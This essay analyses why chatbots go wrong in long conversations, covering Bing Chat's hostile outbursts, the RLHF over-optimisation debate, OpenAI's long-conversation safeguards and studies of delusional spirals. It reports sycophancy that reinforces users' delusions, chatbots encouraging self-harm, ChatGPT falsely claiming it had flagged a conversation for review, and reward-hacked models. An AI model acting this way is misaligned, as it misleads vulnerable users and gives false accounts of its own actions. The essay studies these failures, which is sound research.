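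Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that a "tagging issue" in long conversations caused the model to mix up who had said what. If a user wrote rude or strange messages for several turns, the model could start predicting the user's next message instead of replying, and so continue the argument.

This could happen even with a good reward. If a chat model loses track of the markers that separate speakers, the most probable next message after ten angry ones may well be another angry one. Parakhin's account also explains why starting a new conversation would help. It explains the threat over the published instructions less well, because there the chatbot was defending its own position rather than imitating the user's.

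Neither Microsoft nor Parakhin published failure rates by turn, so their claim about length is hard to check. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). Parakhin wrote that most use involved one to three turns, and that his team had only recently discovered the "drift" in long conversations. Long sessions could account for most of the bad replies only if such replies were far more frequent in them, and the public examples don't include the figures needed to tell whether they were.

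Microsoft first made users restart a conversation after roughly 10 to 15 messages, which Parakhin called the fastest fix but not the best one. It then limited users to five turns per session and 50 requests a day. When Parakhin asked his Twitter followers whether to relax the limits, 94 per cent of the 64 who voted wanted more than the six turns and 60 requests he had suggested. He explained that longer sessions would need a second call to a model to detect changes of topic, which would use up scarce computing capacity.

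A turn limit is a sensible precaution, but it provides little evidence about the cause. In the earlier example with a constant 2 per cent risk per turn, a user who asks 50 questions has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a conversation go wrong, whether in one long session or ten short ones. The limit only makes the bad conversation end sooner, so fewer alarming screenshots after its introduction would not prove that length had raised the risk at each turn. Short sessions would equally hide a fault caused by an over-optimised reward.

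By 1 March, about 90 per cent of users could choose between several modes, including Creative and Precise. Parakhin said the modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", different prompts and other changes. With so many changes in a few weeks, no improvement in the chatbot's behaviour can be credited to any single one.

### Where the over-optimisation hypothesis came from

Hubinger's own worry was that Bing Chat ran on a larger pretrained model than ChatGPT, and that hostile, goal-directed behaviour was harder to remove from larger models. He pointed to the study by Perez and colleagues, of which he was a co-author. People in the discussion under his post suggested many other causes:

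- The developers had done little or no RLHF, leaving something close to a pretrained model that was guessing how a character called Bing Chat would behave.
- They had given raters different instructions, or had deliberately trained a different personality.
- RLHF had gone down an unlucky path, since small differences early in training can lead to quite different characters.
- The standing instructions, which were repetitive and apparently told the chatbot to resist manipulation, had made its replies repetitive and suspicious.

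A later edit to one comment added the possibility that the model "might be overoptimized", because its personality resembled those of other over-optimised models. The comment gave no evidence about Bing Chat's training. At this stage, the only support for the hypothesis was this resemblance, so its strength depends on how close the resemblance is and whether anything else could produce it.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay about language models that keep returning to the same outputs, discusses two over-optimised models that people on the forum knew about. The first is Stiennon and colleagues' summariser, which produced summaries ending in "pls halp" when over-optimised. It could also be rude, and one of its summaries called a workplace policy "dumbass". Its reward model had learned to judge summaries, and nobody had set out to reward insults. An over-optimised model can therefore become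 abrasive even though its raters didn't want that, which makes the comparison with Bing Chat more plausible.

The second example comes from OpenAI, where researchers including Paul Christiano accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever prompt they gave it, its story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot moved there fairly naturally. At least once, the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

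A likely reason is that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and rated weddings as positive with much more confidence than other happy events. If it scored a wedding at 0.99 and a successful job interview at 0.80, although readers would find them equally cheerful, then at a KL coefficient β of 0.05 the best policy would multiply the odds of a wedding against an interview by e^(0.19/0.05), or about 45. These scores are invented, but they illustrate how a small overestimate can lead very different stories to the same ending.

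Unlike the summaries, the wedding stories start normally and then drift, so they are a closer match for a conversation that begins well and goes wrong. But each story drifted within a single piece of text. Training a chatbot in the same way on single replies would explain why it brought up weddings in its first reply, but not why it waited until the fifteenth.

Bing Chat fits both examples poorly because its hostility depended on the conversation. By most accounts, it was reasonably polite when people asked ordinary questions and became hostile once an argument started or a search turned up something provocative. The over-optimised summariser used its template for nearly every post, and the sentiment model ended up writing about weddings in response to almost any prompt.

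*Mysteries of mode collapse* also shows the risk of inferring a cause from similar behaviour. Much of the essay concerns text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly identical answers to questions such as "are bugs real?" Its replies usually returned to the same conclusion even after someone rewrote part of them. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the original pretrained model spread its choices fairly evenly. The essay first attributed this behaviour to RLHF, but a correction later reported that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

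The mistaken attribution had gone uncorrected through months of conversations with dozens of people. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a method it described only as "similar but slightly different". A model can therefore develop habits that look like over-optimisation without reinforcement learning against a reward model, and testers who see only its replies can easily misjudge how it was trained.

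### Branwen's explanation without RLHF

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed the main rival explanation in the same discussion. He argued that Bing Chat was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, not an RLHF-trained relative of ChatGPT. Microsoft already had years of experience with chatbots and large collections of casual conversation. Branwen thought it had put OpenAI's new model into its existing system and trained it much like its earlier ones. Training on casual conversation could account for the emoji and the emotional tone.

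His explanation may also account for trouble late in a conversation. The good dialogues that a fine-tuned model imitates contain few examples of recovering from a bad reply, so the chatbot has had little training in how to continue after insulting a user. The insult stays in the input, and the next reply may be worse. Gao, Zhan and colleagues blamed this problem, known as covariate shift, for weaker replies at later turns. It can occur without a faulty reward.

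Branwen considered the filters a second weakness. A classifier can catch violence or other harms that its designers listed in advance, but repeating a phrase or using too many emoji breaks no obvious rule.

He added that if OpenAI had applied RLHF before handing the model over, Microsoft's later fine-tuning might have undone most of it, though he knew of no case in which anyone had tried this. The chatbot would then have been trained with a reward model at some point, but the reward model would have had little influence on its final behaviour.

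### How good the evidence is

Branwen's first piece of evidence was Microsoft's launch presentation. Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for such models at Microsoft, said that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning". She described a simulator in which the model played a hostile user and held thousands of potentially harmful conversations with Bing. The model then labelled the results, following guidelines Microsoft adapted from those used by expert linguists. Bird did not mention RLHF or reinforcement learning.

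Bird's failure to mention RLHF is weak evidence that the developers didn't use it. Many people in the field use "fine-tuning" for any training after pretraining, including RLHF, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. A speaker at a product launch also has little reason to name the algorithm. Suppose the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, and such a talk would leave out RLHF 80 per cent of the time even if the developers had used it. Bird's silence would then raise the probability that they hadn't used it from 50 to only 56 per cent.

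Branwen also thought that a model trained with RLHF would not have produced thousands of violations so easily. But Bird described thousands of attempts to provoke the chatbot, and didn't say how many succeeded. Microsoft used the simulator to test whole conversations before release, which makes it more surprising that the team discovered the drift so late.

A later Wall Street Journal report offers stronger evidence. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without further training. OpenAI reportedly said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre replies, but Microsoft released the chatbot anyway.

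This supports Branwen's claims that Bing Chat used a GPT-4 model and that Microsoft rushed its release, but it doesn't show what kind of training was missing. Branwen called the report further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but the wording would also fit a model that had a short or careless round of RLHF. The warning makes over-optimisation less likely. If OpenAI was right that more training would help, the model was probably undertrained. An over-optimised model could still benefit from training against a better reward, but more training against the same reward would make it worse.

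Parakhin's statements are ambiguous. He described the chatbot as the result of gradual changes, starting with a model called Turing-Megatron and ending with the best model OpenAI had produced to date. Branwen read the March remark about "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" as a sign that RLHF was new, but it may mean only that the modes used differently trained models. The remark establishes that RLHF was part of the product by then, but not whether it was used in the version available to users in February.

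Parakhin also acknowledged that the chatbot kept repeating the same few jokes, and said that only gradual improvement of the model could fix this. The repetition is weak evidence against Branwen's claim that the chatbot had not been trained with RLHF. A lack of variety is common after RLHF, but text-davinci-002 showed it too, and that model was trained without RLHF.

Complaints about the chatbot predate its launch. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a message posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A user in India had complained of rude replies from a new Bing chat mode in a dispute that began over Sophia, another AI, which the user considered better. One reply included the lines "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior."

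Parakhin had written that the chatbot ran for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The forum message contradicts him, at least about what users had reported. It also rules out explanations that depend on the February publicity, such as the idea that the chatbot turned hostile because it kept finding articles about its own hostility.

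The message doesn't show whether RLHF was used, because it isn't clear which model was answering in November. If it was still Turing-Megatron, the chatbot behaved the same way after the model changed, and the cause was probably Microsoft's instructions or dialogue data. If it was already OpenAI's model, the complaint shows only that the fault was several months old.

Branwen later added a note to his comment that Sydney's identity as a GPT-4 model without RLHF "has now been confirmed". The Wall Street Journal's report is good support for the GPT-4 part, but the absence of RLHF has not been confirmed. Branwen's claim about it still rests on inference from that report and from what Bird and Parakhin said or left out. The inference is plausible, and it is better supported than the over-optimisation hypothesis, which nobody backed with any information about the training.

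A lack of RLHF wouldn't fully explain the behaviour either. One participant in a related discussion noted that text-davinci-002 and early versions of Google's LaMDA had no RLHF, yet didn't repeat themselves as Bing Chat did. On this view, poor fine-tuning data caused the problem, and better examples might have produced a much better chatbot without reinforcement learning.

### Whether Bing Chat was sycophantic

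Participants also disagreed about sycophancy. Perez and colleagues had found that large models tended to repeat a user's opinions, with or without RLHF. One participant found this hard to reconcile with Bing Chat, whose "utter lack of sycophancy" seemed among its most striking traits. When the same person had tried to reproduce the finding with OpenAI's models, some of those trained on human feedback were sycophantic, but none of the purely pretrained ones were. If that pattern held for Bing, its lack of sycophancy would suggest that it had little training on human feedback, as Branwen claimed.

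Branwen didn't accept the description, even though it would have helped his case. He replied that the chatbot was cooperative at first and became combative only after an argument began or a search returned something provocative. He also noted that in Perez and colleagues' results, the largest model without RLHF repeated the user's view about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Training on dialogues in which people argue could easily weaken this tendency. He concluded that the evidence was ambiguous.

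Part of the disagreement comes from treating every response to a user's cues as sycophancy. A chatbot that answers anger with anger is following the user's tone, as Microsoft said, but it isn't telling the user what they want to hear. By contrast, when Roose asked for dark fantasies, the chatbot gave him roughly what he had asked for, though his later attempts to change the subject failed.

The Avatar exchange is the clearest evidence against an over-optimised reward for user approval. When the user correctly told Bing Chat what year it was, Bing Chat refused to agree. A model trained too hard on approval should have given in, much as Claude 1.3 did when users questioned its correct answers. The exchange doesn't rule out some other reward, such as one for protecting confidential instructions or standing firm against manipulation, but there is no evidence that Microsoft used one.

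### What follows if there was no RLHF

If Branwen is right, there was no RLHF reward model to over-optimise, so Bing Chat, the best-known example of a chatbot going wrong in long sessions, can't support the over-optimisation explanation. Microsoft's automatic labels could in principle have acted as a proxy, for example if engineers had repeatedly kept whichever version had the fewest replies labelled harmful. But such selection is weak compared with reinforcement learning, and it would have favoured replies labelled harmless, so it is unlikely to have produced threats to users.

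If he is wrong and the February model did have RLHF, the case still offers little support for over-optimisation. Nobody has published the model's proxy or gold rewards, an earlier checkpoint to compare it with, or a reward model's scores for the hostile replies. Confusion about speakers, imitation of the user's tone and poor dialogue data would remain possible causes, and each explains more directly why a chat goes wrong after an argument has begun.

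None of this counts against over-optimisation in other chatbots. The summariser and the wedding stories show that it happens to language models, and a developer who trained a chatbot hard against a faulty reward could get a similar result. Later outbursts in Sydney's style may have another cause, however. By 2024 people were reporting Sydney-like personalities in Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Transcripts of the original had by then spread across the web, so a newer model could have learned the character from its pretraining text, whatever reward its developers used afterwards.

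## What happens to behaviour as conversations grow longer

Microsoft blamed long sessions for some of Bing Chat's strange replies but published no failure rates by turn. Since 2025, OpenAI has acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT, and people whose conversations with chatbots ended badly have given researchers their transcripts. This evidence covers whole conversations and suggests several reasons why a chatbot might go wrong late in a chat. Most of these reasons could apply even if the training reward had been accurate.

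### OpenAI's statements about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. The post included no failure rates.

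"Degrade" probably means that a long transcript weakens the training's effect on the next reply. The training itself can't wear off during a chat, because the model's weights don't change. This weakening is almost the opposite of over-optimisation, in which training changes replies too much.

Someone with access to the model could tell which of these has happened by giving the same transcript to the chatbot and to its starting policy. Suppose the starting policy would write a certain unsafe reply 10 per cent of the time. If the chatbot writes it 9 per cent of the time, safety training has almost no effect at that point in the conversation. If the chatbot writes it 40 per cent of the time, training has made the reply more likely, and the reward may be the cause. OpenAI's post doesn't include this comparison.

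Instructions at the start of a conversation can also lose influence as the input grows. Instructions of 500 tokens make up half of a 1,000-token input but only 0.5 per cent of a 100,000-token one. A model can learn to give early instructions more weight than their share of the input, but it probably needs training on long inputs to do so. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long autonomous tasks, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. If the same holds for chat, early instructions lose influence because models get too little training on long inputs, rather than because of over-optimisation.

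OpenAI announced progress on long chats in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable on a test it had built from long, realistic conversations that were especially likely to make a model fail. OpenAI doesn't say whether this is a share of replies or of conversations. If each reply independently had a 95 per cent chance of being safe, only about 8 per cent of conversations with 50 replies would contain no unsafe reply.

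OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, dealt with risks that become clear only over time. A question about medication may look ordinary unless the model connects it to something the user wrote an hour earlier. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to make such connections and introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones.

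OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and reported how much the rate of safe responses improved:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the figures are relative, a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent. The gains still suggest that some unsafe replies occurred because the model made too little use of earlier messages. A chatbot can fail in this way without becoming more flattering or hostile.

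These tests compare successive versions of ChatGPT, which differ in many ways, rather than one model before and after RLHF or at several optimisation strengths. Outsiders also have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

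### Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT

Adler has studied one of the longest transcripts available to an outsider. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that his conversation with ChatGPT lasted about 300 hours over about three weeks and exceeded a million words. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency.

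Adler ran the transcript through automatic classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had developed to detect flattery and similar behaviour. Futurism reports that more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent affirmed that Brooks was unique. The agreement figure came from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

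Those percentages come from a conversation that people studied because it had gone badly wrong. Without the same figures for ordinary conversations, nobody can tell how unusual they are. They also don't show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable over the three weeks. It may have agreed just as readily on the first day, when the ideas it was agreeing with were less extreme.

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update by the end of April, so the extra reward for thumbs-up ratings in that update can't have been the only cause of what happened in May. The version that replaced it was reportedly also sycophantic.

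Near the end, Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion and told it that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, it insisted that it was, and a few hours later it claimed to have submitted "multiple critical flags". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do any of this.

Sycophancy could explain these false claims, since Brooks wanted to hear that someone would look into the matter. But the later claims also continued a story that ChatGPT had already begun, and a language model tends to continue what is in its input. To separate these causes, one could delete the first false claim from the transcript and check whether the model still makes the later ones.

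Brooks escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, which did not share his long history with ChatGPT. A copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier rounds also graded more accurately in the essay experiment. But Gemini is a different model, so a fresh session with ChatGPT would have been a fairer test of what the history contributed. Nolan reports that Adler wants chatbots to nudge users to start new sessions.

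### Transcripts from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest collection of such cases. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced psychological harm, one of whom had died by suicide. Some volunteered through a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers left out logs that were in other languages, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion.

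Every case in the collection had a bad outcome, so the study has no comparison group. Ordinary chat logs are private, and the researchers wanted to describe harmful conversations, not compare them with harmless ones. Because the collection includes only conversations that eventually went wrong, later messages will tend to look worse than early ones even if the risk per turn never rose.

A Gemini model labelled each message for the presence of 28 behaviours, with the three preceding messages as context. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9 per cent of the 560 labels that were checked. At least one sign of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages by one of the paper's counts, and in more than 70 per cent by another, which averages across participants. Some of the signs are fairly mild, such as restating what the user had said, which appeared in 36.3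 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

Moore and colleagues report that declarations of romantic interest and the chatbot's claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards in these areas may weaken over many turns. Their main evidence is a statistical model that predicts how many messages will follow a given message. When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

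That result compares longer conversations with shorter ones, so it doesn't show that chatbots become more romantic as a conversation goes on. The researchers adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, which means that a message with twice as many messages remaining comes from a conversation twice as long. For example, a message a quarter of the way through a 40-message conversation has 30 messages after it, while one a quarter of the way through an 80-message conversation has 60. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk to a chatbot for a long time may be more likely to become attached to it.

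The transcripts contain better evidence of imitation. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. These figures fit Microsoft's earlier statement that Bing Chat sometimes mirrored its users' tone. A reward for user approval could strengthen such mirroring, but a model that has only learned to continue dialogue would also tend to return a user's affection.

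The 19 users had 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages. Since the average was about 82, a minority of very long conversations must account for most of the text. A conversation's length can also understate how much history it carries. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations, so they began with something from the old ones.

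The transcripts offer limited evidence on OpenAI's specific claim about suicide hotlines. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The paper doesn't break these rates down by conversation length, so they can't show whether the safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

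### How users and chatbots influence each other

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the order of messages. It used nearly the same number of messages, also from 19 users, and labelled each one by whether it endorsed a delusion. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3 per cent of their messages and chatbots in 28.6 per cent of theirs.

The researchers then estimated how much a delusional message raises the odds of further ones. In their model, each such message adds an amount to the log-odds that shrinks with every later turn. After n turns, the remaining influence is

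b · e^(−λn)

where b is the initial strength and λ is the rate of decay. The researchers fitted b and λ separately for four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each of them on itself. The next table converts the average fitted values into multiples of the odds. It assumes that influence has already decayed by one step when the next message arrives, which fits the distribution of influence in the paper.

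| Influence of one delusional message | Next message | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| User on own later messages | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost disappears by the third reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect its later replies for much longer. Imitation of the user can therefore explain a sudden change in behaviour better than a lasting one.

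Influence that fades slowly can also build up over a conversation. Under the fitted values, an average chatbot has a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply if nothing earlier in the conversation was delusional. After a long unbroken run of endorsements, the chance is about 81 per cent, even if the user has stopped writing delusional messages. Three consecutive sensible replies would lower it to 32 per cent. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

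A fault from training could combine with this self-reinforcement. If optimisation against a flattering reward doubled the odds of endorsing a delusion on any given turn, the 7 per cent chance would become 13 per cent and the 81 per cent chance 90 per cent. Once a long run had built up, the chatbot would write an average of nearly nine more endorsements before its next sensible reply, instead of about four. Delusional spells would start almost twice as often and last about twice as long, even though training had the same effect at every turn.

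Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which chatbots had no influence on users, and it matched the data much worse. They take this as support for mutual reinforcement, in which user and chatbot each strengthen the other's false beliefs. They acknowledge that the result shows only that chatbots' messages help predict users' later ones. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject could produce a similar pattern without either side persuading the other.

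The labels may exaggerate how long influence lasts. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so it may have labelled an ambiguous message delusional because of those earlier messages. Separately, about a quarter of the chatbot messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters.

According to Mehta and colleagues, the chatbots' consistency with their own earlier messages mattered more in these episodes than sycophancy, which gets most of the blame in public discussion. This fits the experiments in which models repeated their own words, answers or cheating. It is evidence against agreement with the user as the whole explanation, but the reward could still have made the first endorsement more likely. The transcripts can't show how large that effect was, because at least half of the participants mainly used GPT-4o and the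 study includes no version of it from before RLHF.

### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

A delusion can also grow when the chatbot's behaviour doesn't change at all. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, demonstrated this with a simulated user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. (Such a reasoner is called Bayesian.)

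The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50 per cent sure. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.

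The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds on the belief it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She is 60 per cent sure of the false belief after one report in its favour, 69 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three. As her confidence grows, she becomes more likely to repeat the false belief, and the sycophantic chatbot then supports it again. Once the reports for the false belief outnumber the others by twelve, she is more than 99 per cent sure of it, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

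The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, a simulated user can spiral only after an unlucky run of evidence. The chance that misleading reports ever outnumber accurate ones by twelve is (0.4/0.6)¹², about 0.8 per cent. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half the simulated users spiralled. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

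To check that agreement, and not just false information, was causing the spirals, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of what the user thought. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every level above zero.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. The settings of the simulation determine how often each kind of chatbot supports the opinion that the user states:

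| Chatbot | When she states the truth | When she states the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, but reports only true evidence | 84% | 64% |
| Sycophantic, and invents evidence | 100% | 100% |

In 64 per cent of rounds, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the user's false belief, so a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can reinforce that belief more often than it corrects it.

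Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. When the chatbot could invent evidence and was sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds, warned users were still at greater risk than users of an impartial chatbot. The risk fell at higher rates of sycophancy because constant agreement was easier to notice.

The simulation offers a reason why a fault equally present at every turn should do its damage late, which the over-optimisation hypothesis lacks. The chatbot is as sycophantic in the first round as in the hundredth, but the user's confidence grows over the conversation. If over-optimisation made a chatbot more sycophantic, more of its users would spiral, and they would do so after many turns.

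But the simulation does not test where sycophancy comes from. Chandra and colleagues attribute it to RLHF, citing earlier research, but vary the rate of sycophancy directly without training a model. Yang and colleagues had traced most of the sycophancy in three open models to stages before preference training. To connect the simulation with optimisation strength, researchers could measure how sycophantic a real model is at several points during RLHF and use those rates in the simulation.

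The simulation's chatbot also responds only to the user's latest opinion and not to its own earlier messages, although Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four influences. Adding that influence would probably produce longer spirals. The simulation also applies only to false beliefs, so it can't explain why Bing Chat argued with a user who had the right date.

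### Drift away from the assistant persona

A language model can write in the voice of many characters, and developers train it to answer as a helpful assistant by default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this default persona to one direction in the model's hidden states. Researchers can estimate how close the model is to its usual persona by measuring how far a hidden state lies along that direction. The paper concludes that people can use certain prompts to move a model away from this persona, and that the model can also drift away naturally in some kinds of conversation.

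If the kind of conversation matters, length alone is a poor predictor of trouble. A conversation about the chatbot's feelings may disturb its persona more than a longer one about spreadsheets. The transcripts collected by Moore and colleagues suggest that content may matter in this way. When users treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely as usual to imply within the next three messages that it was sentient. But the researchers had no access to the chatbots' hidden states, so they couldn't check whether the persona had drifted.

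Persona drift might also explain why safety training seems to weaken. Zhao and colleagues found that habits taught under a persona far from the default mostly stayed confined to that persona. If safe habits learned by the default assistant also don't fully carry over to other personas, a model that drifts will lose some of those habits. This could happen without any fault in the reward.

If persona drift causes the bad behaviour, moving the hidden state back towards the assistant end should stop it, but if over-optimisation has made the default assistant itself a flatterer, the same change should leave the flattery in place or even increase it. Both explanations could be true of the same chatbot. An overly agreeable assistant might go along with a user's request to play a lover or an awakened machine, and then drift into a persona with fewer safe habits.

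Other changes can accumulate too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Geng and co-authors cited by Moore and colleagues, found substantial changes in how models answered a moral dilemma and used tools after ten rounds of discussion. Brooks and the other users got into trouble in far longer conversations.

### Comparing stages of training turn by turn

The transcript studies, OpenAI's published tests and the Bayesian simulation all lack a turn-by-turn comparison of a model before and after RLHF, or at several optimisation strengths. They can show that behaviour goes wrong in long conversations and suggest how, but not whether stronger optimisation makes late failures more likely.

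Other research covers parts of this comparison. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy before and after preference training in a multi-turn test, but published scores only for whole exchanges. FIGS counted sycophantic failures at each of five turns, but not at successive stages of training. Gao, Zhan and colleagues compared trained models with their starting model at each turn, but they measured the quality of replies, not runaway behaviour.

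Researchers could adapt an existing test to fill the gap. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for evaluating chatbots on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people. According to Stanford University (2026), it gives each model the same 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm and examines how the model responds. The histories contain 12,591 messages, or about 21 each. Since every model continues from the same text, differences in user behaviour can't explain differences between the replies.

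Researchers could give the same histories to copies of one model saved at different points during RLHF. By also cutting each history off after 5, 10 or 20 messages, they could test whether training multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by a constant factor or by one that grows with the length of the conversation.

Replaying old transcripts tests each saved copy of the model on conversations in which a different chatbot wrote the earlier replies. A copy saved early in training might never have written those replies, so the test would measure how well it recovers from another chatbot's mistakes rather than how often it would make its own. Letting each copy hold full conversations with a simulated user would measure both, but the results would depend on how realistically the simulated user behaved.
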